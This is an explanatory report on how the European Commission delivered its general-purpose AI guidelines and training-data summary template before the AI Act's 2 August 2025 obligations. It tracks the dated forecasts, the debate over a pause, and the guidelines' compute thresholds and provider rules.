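# The European Commission's guidelines and training-data template for general-purpose AI: promised dates, doubts and delivery before 2 August 2025

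## What the Commission had to deliver, and the dates it gave up to May 2025

The European Commission published its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models on 18 July 2025 and its template for summarising training data on 24 July, so providers had both documents before their duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August. The Commission had planned to adopt both earlier, in the second quarter of 2025.

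### The duties and their calendar

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers finished AI systems, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which other companies build into their own products. Under the Act's definition, a GPAI model "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can serve many downstream applications. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers online in March 2025, explains that under the recitals, the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general enough if its developer trained it on a large amount of data without human labels (self-supervision).

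A provider is the company, public body or person that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, for money or free of charge. Providers based outside the EU count too. So, usually, does a company that offers its model only as part of a product it sells in the EU.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, puts four duties on providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary"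 of the content they used for training (the Summary).

Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence is free and open and the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. They must still provide the copyright policy and the Summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a class intended for the most advanced models and defined mainly by a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of those models have further duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

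Under *Article 113*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. So has Chapter XII, on penalties, except for Article 101, on fines for GPAI providers. Article 101 applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as do the Commission's powers in Chapter IX to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these GPAI dates.

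A late template would therefore have affected a fairly narrow group at first. The Commission expects a provider to publish the Summary by the day its model goes on the market. A company launching a new model in August 2025 needed the form at once, whereas one whose model had been available since the spring had two more years. Neither risked a Commission fine before August 2026, but the duty was binding from the start and companies needed time to prepare. In early February 2025, Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* advised providers to start collecting the information straight away, because the form would need legal and technical staff to work together.

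### Two documents of unequal legal weight

Article 53 does not leave the form of the Summary to the provider. It must follow "a template provided by the AI Office" (the Template). Until that form existed, a provider could publish any description of its training data it liked and still not have done what the article requires. The Commission drew much the same conclusion when it finally issued the form. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it reasoned that the Template "holds important legal value" precisely because providers must draw up their Summaries according to it. (The notice attributes the Template to the Commission and the Act attributes it to the AI Office. There is no conflict, since the Act treats references to the Office as references to the Commission.)

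The guidelines on the scope of the GPAI obligations (the Guidelines) had a weaker legal basis. *Article 96*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to write guidelines on the practical implementation of the Act and lists subjects for them, such as prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. GPAI models are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so the general duty can cover them. Nothing in Article 53 depends on the Guidelines. When the Commission opened its consultation on the text in April 2025, it announced in *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the Guidelines would not be binding but would explain how it intended to interpret and apply the rules.

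That still mattered to companies, because the Commission also enforces the rules. In its March 2025 answers, the Commission left five matters to be clarified later: what counts as a GPAI model, how it would classify models with systemic risk, how the open-source rules work, which duties apply while a model is still in development, and when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider. It called the last of these "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", since so many organisations modify models built by others. In spring 2025, a firm that had fine-tuned another company's model had no official text that would let it judge with any confidence whether Chapter V covered it.

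Independent experts were drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document to show providers how they might fulfil their duties, and nearly 1,000 participants were commenting on it. The Commission had ruled that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts, so it would not settle who counted as a provider either.

Of the three documents, only the Code had a deadline set in law. Under *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, codes of practice had to be "ready at the latest by 2 May 2025". The Commission said this date would give providers enough time before August. If no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the same article allowed the Commission to set common rules itself.

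Article 53 sets no date for the Template, and Article 96 sets none for guidelines on GPAI models. Legislators can set such dates, as they did in the 2026 amendment for guidance on how the Act fits with EU product legislation, due by 1 August 2027. The only legal pressure to deliver the Template came indirectly from the application date, because the duty to publish a Summary could not work properly without the Template. The Commission set the second-quarter target itself, and missing it did not breach the Act.

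### From the 2024 consultation to the January plan

Work on the Template began with the AI Office's public consultation on the GPAI rules, which ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and drew about 430 responses. Providers objected to naming individual works or web addresses, while rightsholders and civil society groups wanted works disclosed individually. The AI Office used the responses for both the Template and the first draft of the Code, and treated the two processes as linked from then on.

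The Commission set out its timetable on 17 January 2025, in slides that the European AI Office presented to the Code's working group on copyright-related rules, *Template for summary of training data* (2025). *AI model providers, right holders see approach to EU training data template* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that this was the first time participants had seen the Office's approach. The slides gave an outline in three sections, and participants could submit written comments of up to 500 words until 31 January. The Office would present the Template and draft Guidelines to the Code's working groups at the end of February, and the Commission would adopt the two together in the second quarter of 2025. Adoption by the end of that quarter would have left providers at least 33 days before the rules applied.

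The Code had its own tight schedule, originally four drafting rounds up to April 2025 and a final text by 1 May, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first delay came with the third draft, which was due in the week of 17 February. On 21 February the Commission announced on its website that the draft would instead come out at the end of the month or in early March, as Agence Europe reported in *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025). According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis of the drafting, the chairs wanted the text to reflect the feedback they had received and to be legally robust. The draft came out on 11 March.

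### The presentation planned for February

The end-of-February presentation of the Template to the working groups very probably did not take place. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood on 29 March 2025, describes the January outline and the comments on it, then discussions still to come with the member states and the European Parliament. The Commission's notice of July 2025 similarly mentions comments from 111 stakeholders on the preliminary approach, then a draft that the Commission showed to a subgroup of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and to a working group of the Parliament. Neither account mentions a second presentation to the people drafting the Code.

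The silence of two official summaries is not conclusive, but the publishers' association STM, which had every reason to follow the Template closely, was still waiting for it at about the start of June. In *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, STM complained that the AI Office had not yet disclosed key elements, including the Template, even though it was talking to model providers bilaterally.

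The Commission published the draft Guidelines on 22 April, more than seven weeks after the date in the January plan. The draft set out preliminary positions, and the Commission asked the public to reply by 22 May.

### How the date moved in April and May

At the end of March, the Commission's web page still listed the Template for the second quarter. Its dates for the Code were already less definite. One passage gave the end of drafting as "by May 2025", while the timeline further down dated the final version "from May 2025".

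The April consultation brought two different dates for the Guidelines. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Commission seek AI guideline guidance* (2025), published on 24 April, reported that the Commission intended to publish the Guidelines and the Code by May or June. The trade association techUK gave the same months in Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) on 1 May. It noted that the Commission had earlier spoken of May alone, and expected the two documents to appear together. In its press release of 22 April, however, the Commission said only that it expected both "ahead of August 2025".

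The dates are compatible, but the press release also allowed for publication at any time in July, which was more realistic. Replies could arrive until 22 May, so publication that month was close to impossible. A June date would have allowed less than six weeks to read the responses, revise the text and get it through the Commission.

The Code's statutory deadline of 2 May passed without a final text, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. A few days later the AI Office wrote to the participants that it now expected the final Code and the Guidelines "ahead of August 2025". It explained that it had prioritised "extended feedback cycles" at the request of all stakeholders and wanted to allow four weeks for the consultation on the Guidelines, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal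 news report of 7 May that quotes the message. An AI Office official gave much the same explanation to Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, and said the plan was still to publish before 2 August. On 12 May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, narrowed the date for the Code to July, as Newman (2025) reported in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*.

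Newman gave other reasons for the delay, saying that the Commission was trying to align the Code with the Guidelines and to win the support of the large AI companies while the US government was lobbying against the Code. Some evidence supports the second reason. The US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a critical letter in April, and Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would not sign the Code as it then stood. The official who spoke to Kroet denied that American companies were pulling back and described them as "very proactive". The explanations are compatible, since extra weeks for feedback also gave the Commission more time to persuade companies.

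The official reason explains the Code's delay better than the Guidelines' delay. The March draft of the Code did draw objections from opposing sides. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes technology companies and rightsholders as equally unhappy with it, and reports that several governments, including Spain's, wanted a comprehensive revision. The four-week consultation on the Guidelines explains why they could not appear before the end of May, but not why the consultation opened only on 22 April, although the AI Office had meant to have a draft ready in February.

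By the end of May 2025, nobody had announced a new date for the Template. The April press release did not mention it, and the May message, as LexisNexis quoted it, covered only the Code and the Guidelines. Under the January plan, the Commission was to adopt the Template together with the Guidelines, so providers could guess that it too would now come in July. Officially, it was still due in the second quarter, which had one month left, and the Commission had not yet published a full draft.

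## June and July 2025: doubts about the timetable, and publication before the deadline

The Template was still officially due by the end of June when ministers and companies began to discuss postponing the AI Act itself. Over the next eight weeks, press coverage often treated three separate questions as one: whether the GPAI obligations would start on 2 August, when the Code would appear, and when the Guidelines and the Template would appear. Only the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, could change the start date, and only if the Commission first proposed it. Independent experts were finishing the Code. The Commission was responsible for the Guidelines and the Template, and could publish them late without changing the date on which providers' duties began.

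The missing documents were the main argument for postponing the law. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) says the delays had led to speculation that the GPAI obligations might start later. Mätzler and Jokic, in *General-purpose AI models*, attribute the speculation to the lack of Guidelines in particular.

### June: ministers discuss a pause

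In Brussels, to "stop the clock" is to pass a short law that changes the dates in an earlier one. The EU had done this for company sustainability rules earlier in 2025. Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had reportedly proposed delaying the AI Act too, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Hints at Delaying the AI Act* (2025).

Ministers discussed the idea at a meeting in early June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told them that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act if the supporting standards and guidance were late. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the meeting to 5 June. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported on 6 June that she had spoken that day, which is better evidence because the report was published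 the same day.

The remark was conditional and did not specify which parts of the Act might be delayed. Jan Kavalirek, the Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, suggested a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply, which then included the GPAI obligations. Germany was open to an extension. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but not deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, wrote to the Commission on 5 June that companies needed more time than the August date allowed because the Code and other guidelines were still missing.

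A delay to the GPAI obligations was already unlikely for practical reasons. On 4 June the law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected that any pause would probably affect the provisions due in August 2026, such as those on high-risk systems. On 12 June Inside Global Tech noted that the Parliament's last full session before the summer was in the week of 7 July, so the Parliament and the Council would have had to agree on a text before 10 July. That left four weeks, and the Commission had not yet proposed a delay. The postponement of the sustainability rules, one of the fastest EU laws ever, had taken just under seven weeks from proposal to publication.

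Regulators could also give companies more time without a new law. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told the IAPP that data protection authorities had shown "a degree of tolerance" after the Schrems judgments, two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that changed the rules on international data transfers. The duties had applied at once, but the authorities had given organisations time to find a way to comply. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, described a Commission so divided that its officials told the press opposite things. If Zenner was right, that division helps to explain the following month's mixed messages.

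Meanwhile the Commission was still working on the documents. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) record that it presented an earlier version to the member states, through the AI Board, on 30 June, the last day of the quarter in which it had planned to adopt the final text.

### The companies' letters and the Commission's answers

Also on 30 June, a group of 33 European start-up founders and investors published a letter criticising the Code as incomplete. They wrote that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form" (Caroli and Uuk, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, 2025). This was a weak objection to the Code, because the Code was voluntary and the duties had been in the Act for a year. It would have been a stronger objection to the missing Template, because the Act obliges providers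 to follow it.

On 3 July, 46 chief executives sent a second letter asking for a two-year pause for both the high-risk rules and the GPAI obligations. Their companies included Airbus and Mistral AI, the French model developer, according to the IAPP. TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* quotes their request that the Commission propose the pause "before key obligations enter into force". That was hardly possible for the GPAI obligations, because the Parliament's last session week before the summer began on 7 July.

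The two-year delay the executives requested was also out of proportion to the missing GPAI guidance, which the Commission finished publishing three weeks later. They had a better case on the high-risk rules, because companies were waiting for technical standards that had no firm date.

On the same day a Commission spokesperson added to the confusion by saying that the AI Board was discussing when to "implement the Code of Practice", with the end of 2025 as one possibility. The spokesperson had spoken of implementing the Code, not publishing it, but the Cyprus Mail reported the statement as a sign that key guidance might not come until the end of the year, six months late. Also on 3 July, participants in the drafting saw an overview of the final text at their closing meeting.

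Journalists asked the Commission for clarification at its midday briefing on Friday 4 July. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Foo (2025) reported the denial for Reuters in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. The transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) shows that Regnier also distinguished the Code from the law, saying that the Commission would present the Code "in the coming days" and that the date by which signatories would commit to it was still open for discussion.

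Regnier's reason for ruling out a pause was that the legislators had set the deadlines and the Commission had to enforce them. This was a sound answer for August 2025, when there was no time left to change the law. It was less conclusive for the high-risk rules, which Regnier said would start in August 2026, because the Commission could still propose a new date for those. Virkkunen had said that same week that a decision on a pause would come by late August, according to Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*. When a journalist asked at the briefing whether that was still the plan, Regnier did not contradict Virkkunen. (The decision did not come that quickly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, reported on 6 August that companies could expect one in September at the earliest, and that it concerned the high-risk rules.)

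Opponents of a pause mostly worried about its effect on the whole law. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, argued that delay would help companies that wanted less regulation altogether. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara thought some delay acceptable but feared that the Act would lose the momentum it needed if the delay were long, the IAPP reported.

### What was ready on 10 July

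Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk published their reply to the companies on 10 July, a few hours before the Code came out. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that took part in the drafting and supports strict rules for advanced AI. They argued that companies had known about the August date since mid-2024, that Articles 53 and 55 of the Act already contained the duties, and that the Code was only one way to meet them. The AI Office and the experts had also spent two months trying to accommodate the industry, partly in workshops open only to model providers.

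Caroli and Uuk also offered the most plausible reading of the statement about the end of 2025, that companies that signed the Code would get some time to put it into practice before the AI Office took action. Companies that did not sign would have to show the regulator how they complied by other means, and neither group faced fines for another year.

They were right about the law and, within hours, about the Code. But they also wrote that "the compliance tools are ready", when two of them, the Guidelines and the Template, were not. Their article does not mention the Template, which a provider launching a model in August would need.

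The Code appeared later that day, 69 days after its legal deadline. The news service MLex reported at once that the Commission had meant to publish the Guidelines and the Template alongside it, but was still reviewing both internally and had confirmed no date for either. The Guidelines could come "as soon as next week", but the Template "may not be ready" before the rules began to apply on 2 August, according to the version of the report in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI Code of Practice Finalised* (2025). MLex gave this as its own understanding and named no official.

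This was the most specific public warning about the Template, and it was reasonable, because the second quarter had ended ten days earlier without the Template appearing and just over three weeks remained before the deadline. The delay also affected the Code. The AI Office was pressing companies to sign it immediately, but it was unclear whether they would do so before seeing how much they would have to disclose about their training data.

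Bertuzzi (2025) added in the MLex original, *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice*, that the Commission was informally discussing a grace period to ease initial compliance. Six days earlier, Regnier had said there was no grace period. Both statements can be true if Regnier meant the legal deadlines and the officials meant how strictly the AI Office would treat companies in the first months, the kind of tolerance Ustaran had described in June.

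### Publication on 18 and 24 July

The Commission published the Guidelines on Friday 18 July and the Template on Thursday 24 July, 15 and nine days before the application date. Both came after the end of the second quarter. MLex's *AI providers get new EU template to disclose content* (2025) reported the Template's publication that morning. Since 2 August was a Saturday, providers had ten full working days with the Guidelines and six with the Template. The law firm that had advised companies in February to start collecting data early published a commentary titled *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template*.

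According to the covers of both documents, the Commission had approved "the content of the draft Communication", which suggests that formal adoption was still to come. On 30 July, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) still described the Guidelines as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translating it into all EU languages. But on 24 July Virkkunen had referred to "today's template adopted by the Commission", in a statement that Malta's data protection authority reproduced in *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025).

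All 24 language versions of both documents are now online, but neither document's page gives a date for formal adoption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the download page for the Guidelines, gives only the publication date of 18 July, and the Commission's page for the Template gives only 24 July. Based on the description of 30 July, the Guidelines were probably adopted after the obligations began to apply.

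The date of formal adoption makes little difference to providers. From 24 July, they had the form that Article 53 requires. The Guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission had already said in the July text that it would base its enforcement on them. Both documents were therefore available in time for 2 August. Formal adoption matters more for the January plan, in which the Commission had committed to adopting both documents by the end of June. On a strict reading, it missed that target for the Guidelines by more than 18 days.

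### How the statements turned out

The table compares the main dated statements with what happened. It includes one made after publication, on 29 July, when Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) predicted that pressure from inside the EU and from the United States would "likely" force the EU to delay or amend the Act.

| Date (2025) | Who | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
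| 17 January | AI Office | The Commission would adopt the Guidelines and the Template in the second quarter | Missed: published 18 and 24 days after the quarter ended |
| 22 April | Commission | Guidelines and Code expected "ahead of August" | Correct for both |
| 24 April | Lewis Silkin, on the Commission's intentions | Guidelines and Code by May or June | Wrong for both |
| 12 May | Lucilla Sioli, AI Office | Code in July | Correct: 10 July |
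| 4 June | DLA Piper | Any pause would probably affect the provisions due in August 2026 | Correct: the high-risk rules moved |
| 6 June | Virkkunen | Postponing parts of the Act not ruled out if standards and guidelines were late | High-risk rules postponed in 2026, GPAI obligations not |
| Early July | Virkkunen | Decision on a pause by late August | On 6 August, Bertuzzi expected none before September |
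| 3 July | Commission spokesperson | End of 2025 under consideration for implementing the Code | Code published on 10 July; the legal obligations began on 2 August |
| 3 July | Cyprus Mail | Key guidance might come at the end of the year | Code, Guidelines and Template all out by 24 July |
| 4 July | Regnier | Code in the coming days | Correct: six days later |
| 4 July | Regnier | No pause: GPAI obligations in August 2025, high-risk rules in August 2026 | Correct for GPAI, wrong for the high-risk rules |
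| 10 July | Caroli and Uuk | The compliance tools were ready | Correct for the Code that day; Guidelines and Template came 8 and 14 days later |
| 10 July | MLex | Guidelines could come the next week | They did, on the Friday |
| 10 July | MLex | Template might not be ready by 2 August | Published nine days before; cannot be scored |
| 29 July | Stratfor | EU likely to delay or amend the Act | Correct for the Act as a whole; GPAI dates unchanged |

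The Commission missed the second-quarter target it set in January and the May or June date that Lewis Silkin reported in April. It met the other publication dates in the table, which were "ahead of August" for the Guidelines and the Code, and later July and "the coming days" for the Code.

None of these people put a number on their doubts, and the forecasting sites Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket appear to have had no question on the publication of the Guidelines or the Template, or on a delay to the GPAI obligations. Among the nearest questions, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission's AI Office publish a revised draft* was about a new version of the Code and resolved to "no". Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) was about models with systemic risk and stood at 35% in November 2025. Manifold traders bet on the date of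 the Code's third draft, and Polymarket's closest market was on an American AI safety bill.

The doubts about the Template were therefore expressed without probabilities, and "may not be ready" cannot be marked right or wrong because it is compatible with either result. Scoring a forecast requires a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If MLex had put the chance of a late Template at 20%, it would have scored 0.04, which is good. At 70% it would have scored 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. A reader could take "may" to mean either figure. MLex was also describing the state of the Commission's internal review on 10 July, and its description could have been accurate even though the Commission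 finished in time.

### The postponement that came in 2026

The campaign to stop the clock eventually succeeded, but for other parts of the Act. On 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council announced an agreement to postpone the high-risk rules, as Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues reported in *AI Act State of Play* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). These delays of 16 and 12 months are shorter than the two years the chief executives had requested.

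This outcome fits the condition Virkkunen set in June 2025. The delayed standards mattered mainly for the high-risk rules, as Regnier pointed out at the July briefing. The GPAI obligations relied on the Code, the Guidelines and the Template, so once all three were published, a lack of guidance was no longer a reason to postpone the obligations.

The amendment also did not change the enforcement date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. The Commission announced on 31 July 2026 that the AI Office would begin enforcing the GPAI obligations on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

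## The Guidelines of 18 July 2025: who is covered, and how enforcement has followed

To find out whether the AI Office can enforce anything against it, a company has to use the Guidelines to determine whether its model is a GPAI model, whether the model poses systemic risk, whether the company is the provider, and whether the model is on the EU market. A company that adapts someone else's model also has to check the rule on modifications, and one that gives its model away has to check the rule on open source. The Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

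### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

The European Commission chose training compute as its measure because the Act's "significant generality" cannot be measured directly and the recital about models with a billion parameters does not define "a large amount" of training data. Compute grows with both model size and the amount of data. Under the Guidelines, a model is normally a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The April draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP, for models that could generate text or images.

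For many language models, a developer can estimate compute with a standard formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model processes. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to change the parameters. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

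A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, a looser standard than the 5% in the April draft. The table lists the two worked examples alongside some of the unnamed models that the Commission used to justify its thresholds.

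| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | April line (10^22) | July line (10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 | Below | Below |
| Language model, 1.1 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | Above | Below |
| Language model, 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | Above | Below |
| Worked example, 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | Above | Below |
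| Image model, 1 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10^23 | Above | Just above |
| Worked example, 7 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | Above | Above |
| Language model, 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | Above | Above |

In a footnote, the European Commission explained that academic groups and research non-profits had trained the April examples below 10^23 FLOP only for research, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This explains why it dropped the two smallest models from its list, but not why it kept the 3.8-billion-parameter model in July, which is also below the new threshold. That model has almost four times the number of parameters mentioned in the recital, so a court that followed the recital closely might still treat it as a GPAI model.

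The change removed text and image models between the two thresholds from the presumed scope, but many others remained. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary page, states the criterion without exceptions, but the Guidelines allow them in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech, compose music or sharpen images is not a GPAI model even at 10^24 FLOP, while a smaller model is one if it is unusually versatile. The final Guidelines are less favourable to developers of coding models than the April draft was. The draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one too narrow to count, whereas the final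 text omits that example and treats code as a kind of text.

The main objection is that compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons called FLOP a controversial metric, and the Commission conceded in both texts that it is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Through distillation, for example, a small model can learn a great deal from the outputs of a large one, yet its provider does not have to count the compute that trained the large one.

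The Commission answered that companies need a test that is simple to check, and that compute was the most suitable one available. In April it had judged benchmarks too immature for the purpose, and in July it said it might take them into account later. Its answer is reasonable for the lower threshold, where a mistake mostly means some paperwork for a company and the exceptions can correct it. It is weaker for the most capable models, where a mistake could leave a dangerous model without a risk assessment.

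### Does it pose systemic risk?

Here the Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which creates only a presumption. Under the Guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so a notification can arrive long before the model is finished.

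For an ordinary GPAI model, a provider counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it must also count the compute it spent generating synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

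A provider over the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. The argument should become easier to make for older models as newer ones overtake them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

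### Who is the provider, and when is the model on the market?

In most cases the provider is easy to identify. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

The difficult case is a developer that supplies its model only outside the EU, to a company that builds it into a product for the EU. Under the April draft, the developer was the provider regardless. Under the final text, the developer can avoid that role by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, and the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider instead. A European firm that builds on a model whose licence excludes the EU could take on all the duties of a developer, including documenting training it did not carry out.

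A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for example through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app. Internal use counts too if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights.

Later versions do not usually count as new models. The April draft would have treated a provider's own update as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. The European Commission dropped that idea in July and instead counted everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. It also wrote that the extra time for models already on the market before August 2025 covers their whole lifecycle. Together, these passages suggest that a company could release an upgraded version of such a model in 2026 and still have until August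 2027 to comply.

In March 2025, the Commission promised to clarify the duties that apply before a model reaches the market. The Guidelines contain no significant explanation of these duties, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

### When does modifying a model make a company its provider?

The Commission had called this a difficult question, and it changed its answer between April and July. In April, it proposed that a company would become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a GPAI model, a third of the proposed GPAI threshold. For models with systemic risk, the figure was 3 × 10^24. In July, the Commission replaced these fixed amounts with a third of the compute used to train the original model. This is a large change, although Orrick describes the threshold as unchanged.

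Suppose a company takes the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and further trains all its parameters on 100 billion tokens of legal and medical text. By the same formula, the modification uses 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The company would have been a provider under the April threshold, which this exceeds. It is not one under the final text, because the threshold is a third of the original compute, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, ten times what the company used. To become a provider, it would have to train the model on more than 1 trillion tokens.

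The European Commission gave a good reason for making the threshold relative. Training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed limit is stricter for people who modify large models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the April limit would have allowed only seven or eight billion tokens. The July rule allows a third of the number of tokens used in the original training, whatever the model's size.

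Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and Summary cover only the data it added. If the model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also take on the risk-assessment duties and notify the Commission.

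The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold for now, but it expected more to do so as companies use more compute to adapt models. The Guidelines therefore made clear that most firms that fine-tuned a model in 2025 were not covered.

### What does an open-source release exempt?

An open-source release exempts a developer from the two documentation duties and, if the developer is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission explained that the copyright policy and the Summary remain compulsory because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

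A licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. This rules out some licences that developers market as open, including those that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. The final text is more lenient than the draft because it lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

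The Commission also relaxed its position on how developers may earn money. In April, it generally treated paid technical support as charging for the model, but the July guidelines allow optional support and premium versions if the model itself remains free and fully usable without them. A developer still loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it collects users' personal data for anything other than the model's security.

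### The year without enforcement

For the first year, before the Commission could impose fines, the Guidelines relied on cooperation. Providers that expected difficulties were to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. Providers that were training a model over 10^25 FLOP, or planning to release one, had two weeks from 2 August to notify the Office. The Commission promised particular consideration for providers releasing their first systemic-risk model. It did not require providers to retrain older models where that was impossible, but they had to disclose and justify any gap.

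From 2 August 2026, the Commission would impose fines on providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". The wording suggests that a company could avoid a fine by correcting an earlier failure during the first year, which would amount to the informal grace period officials had been discussing in July 2025.

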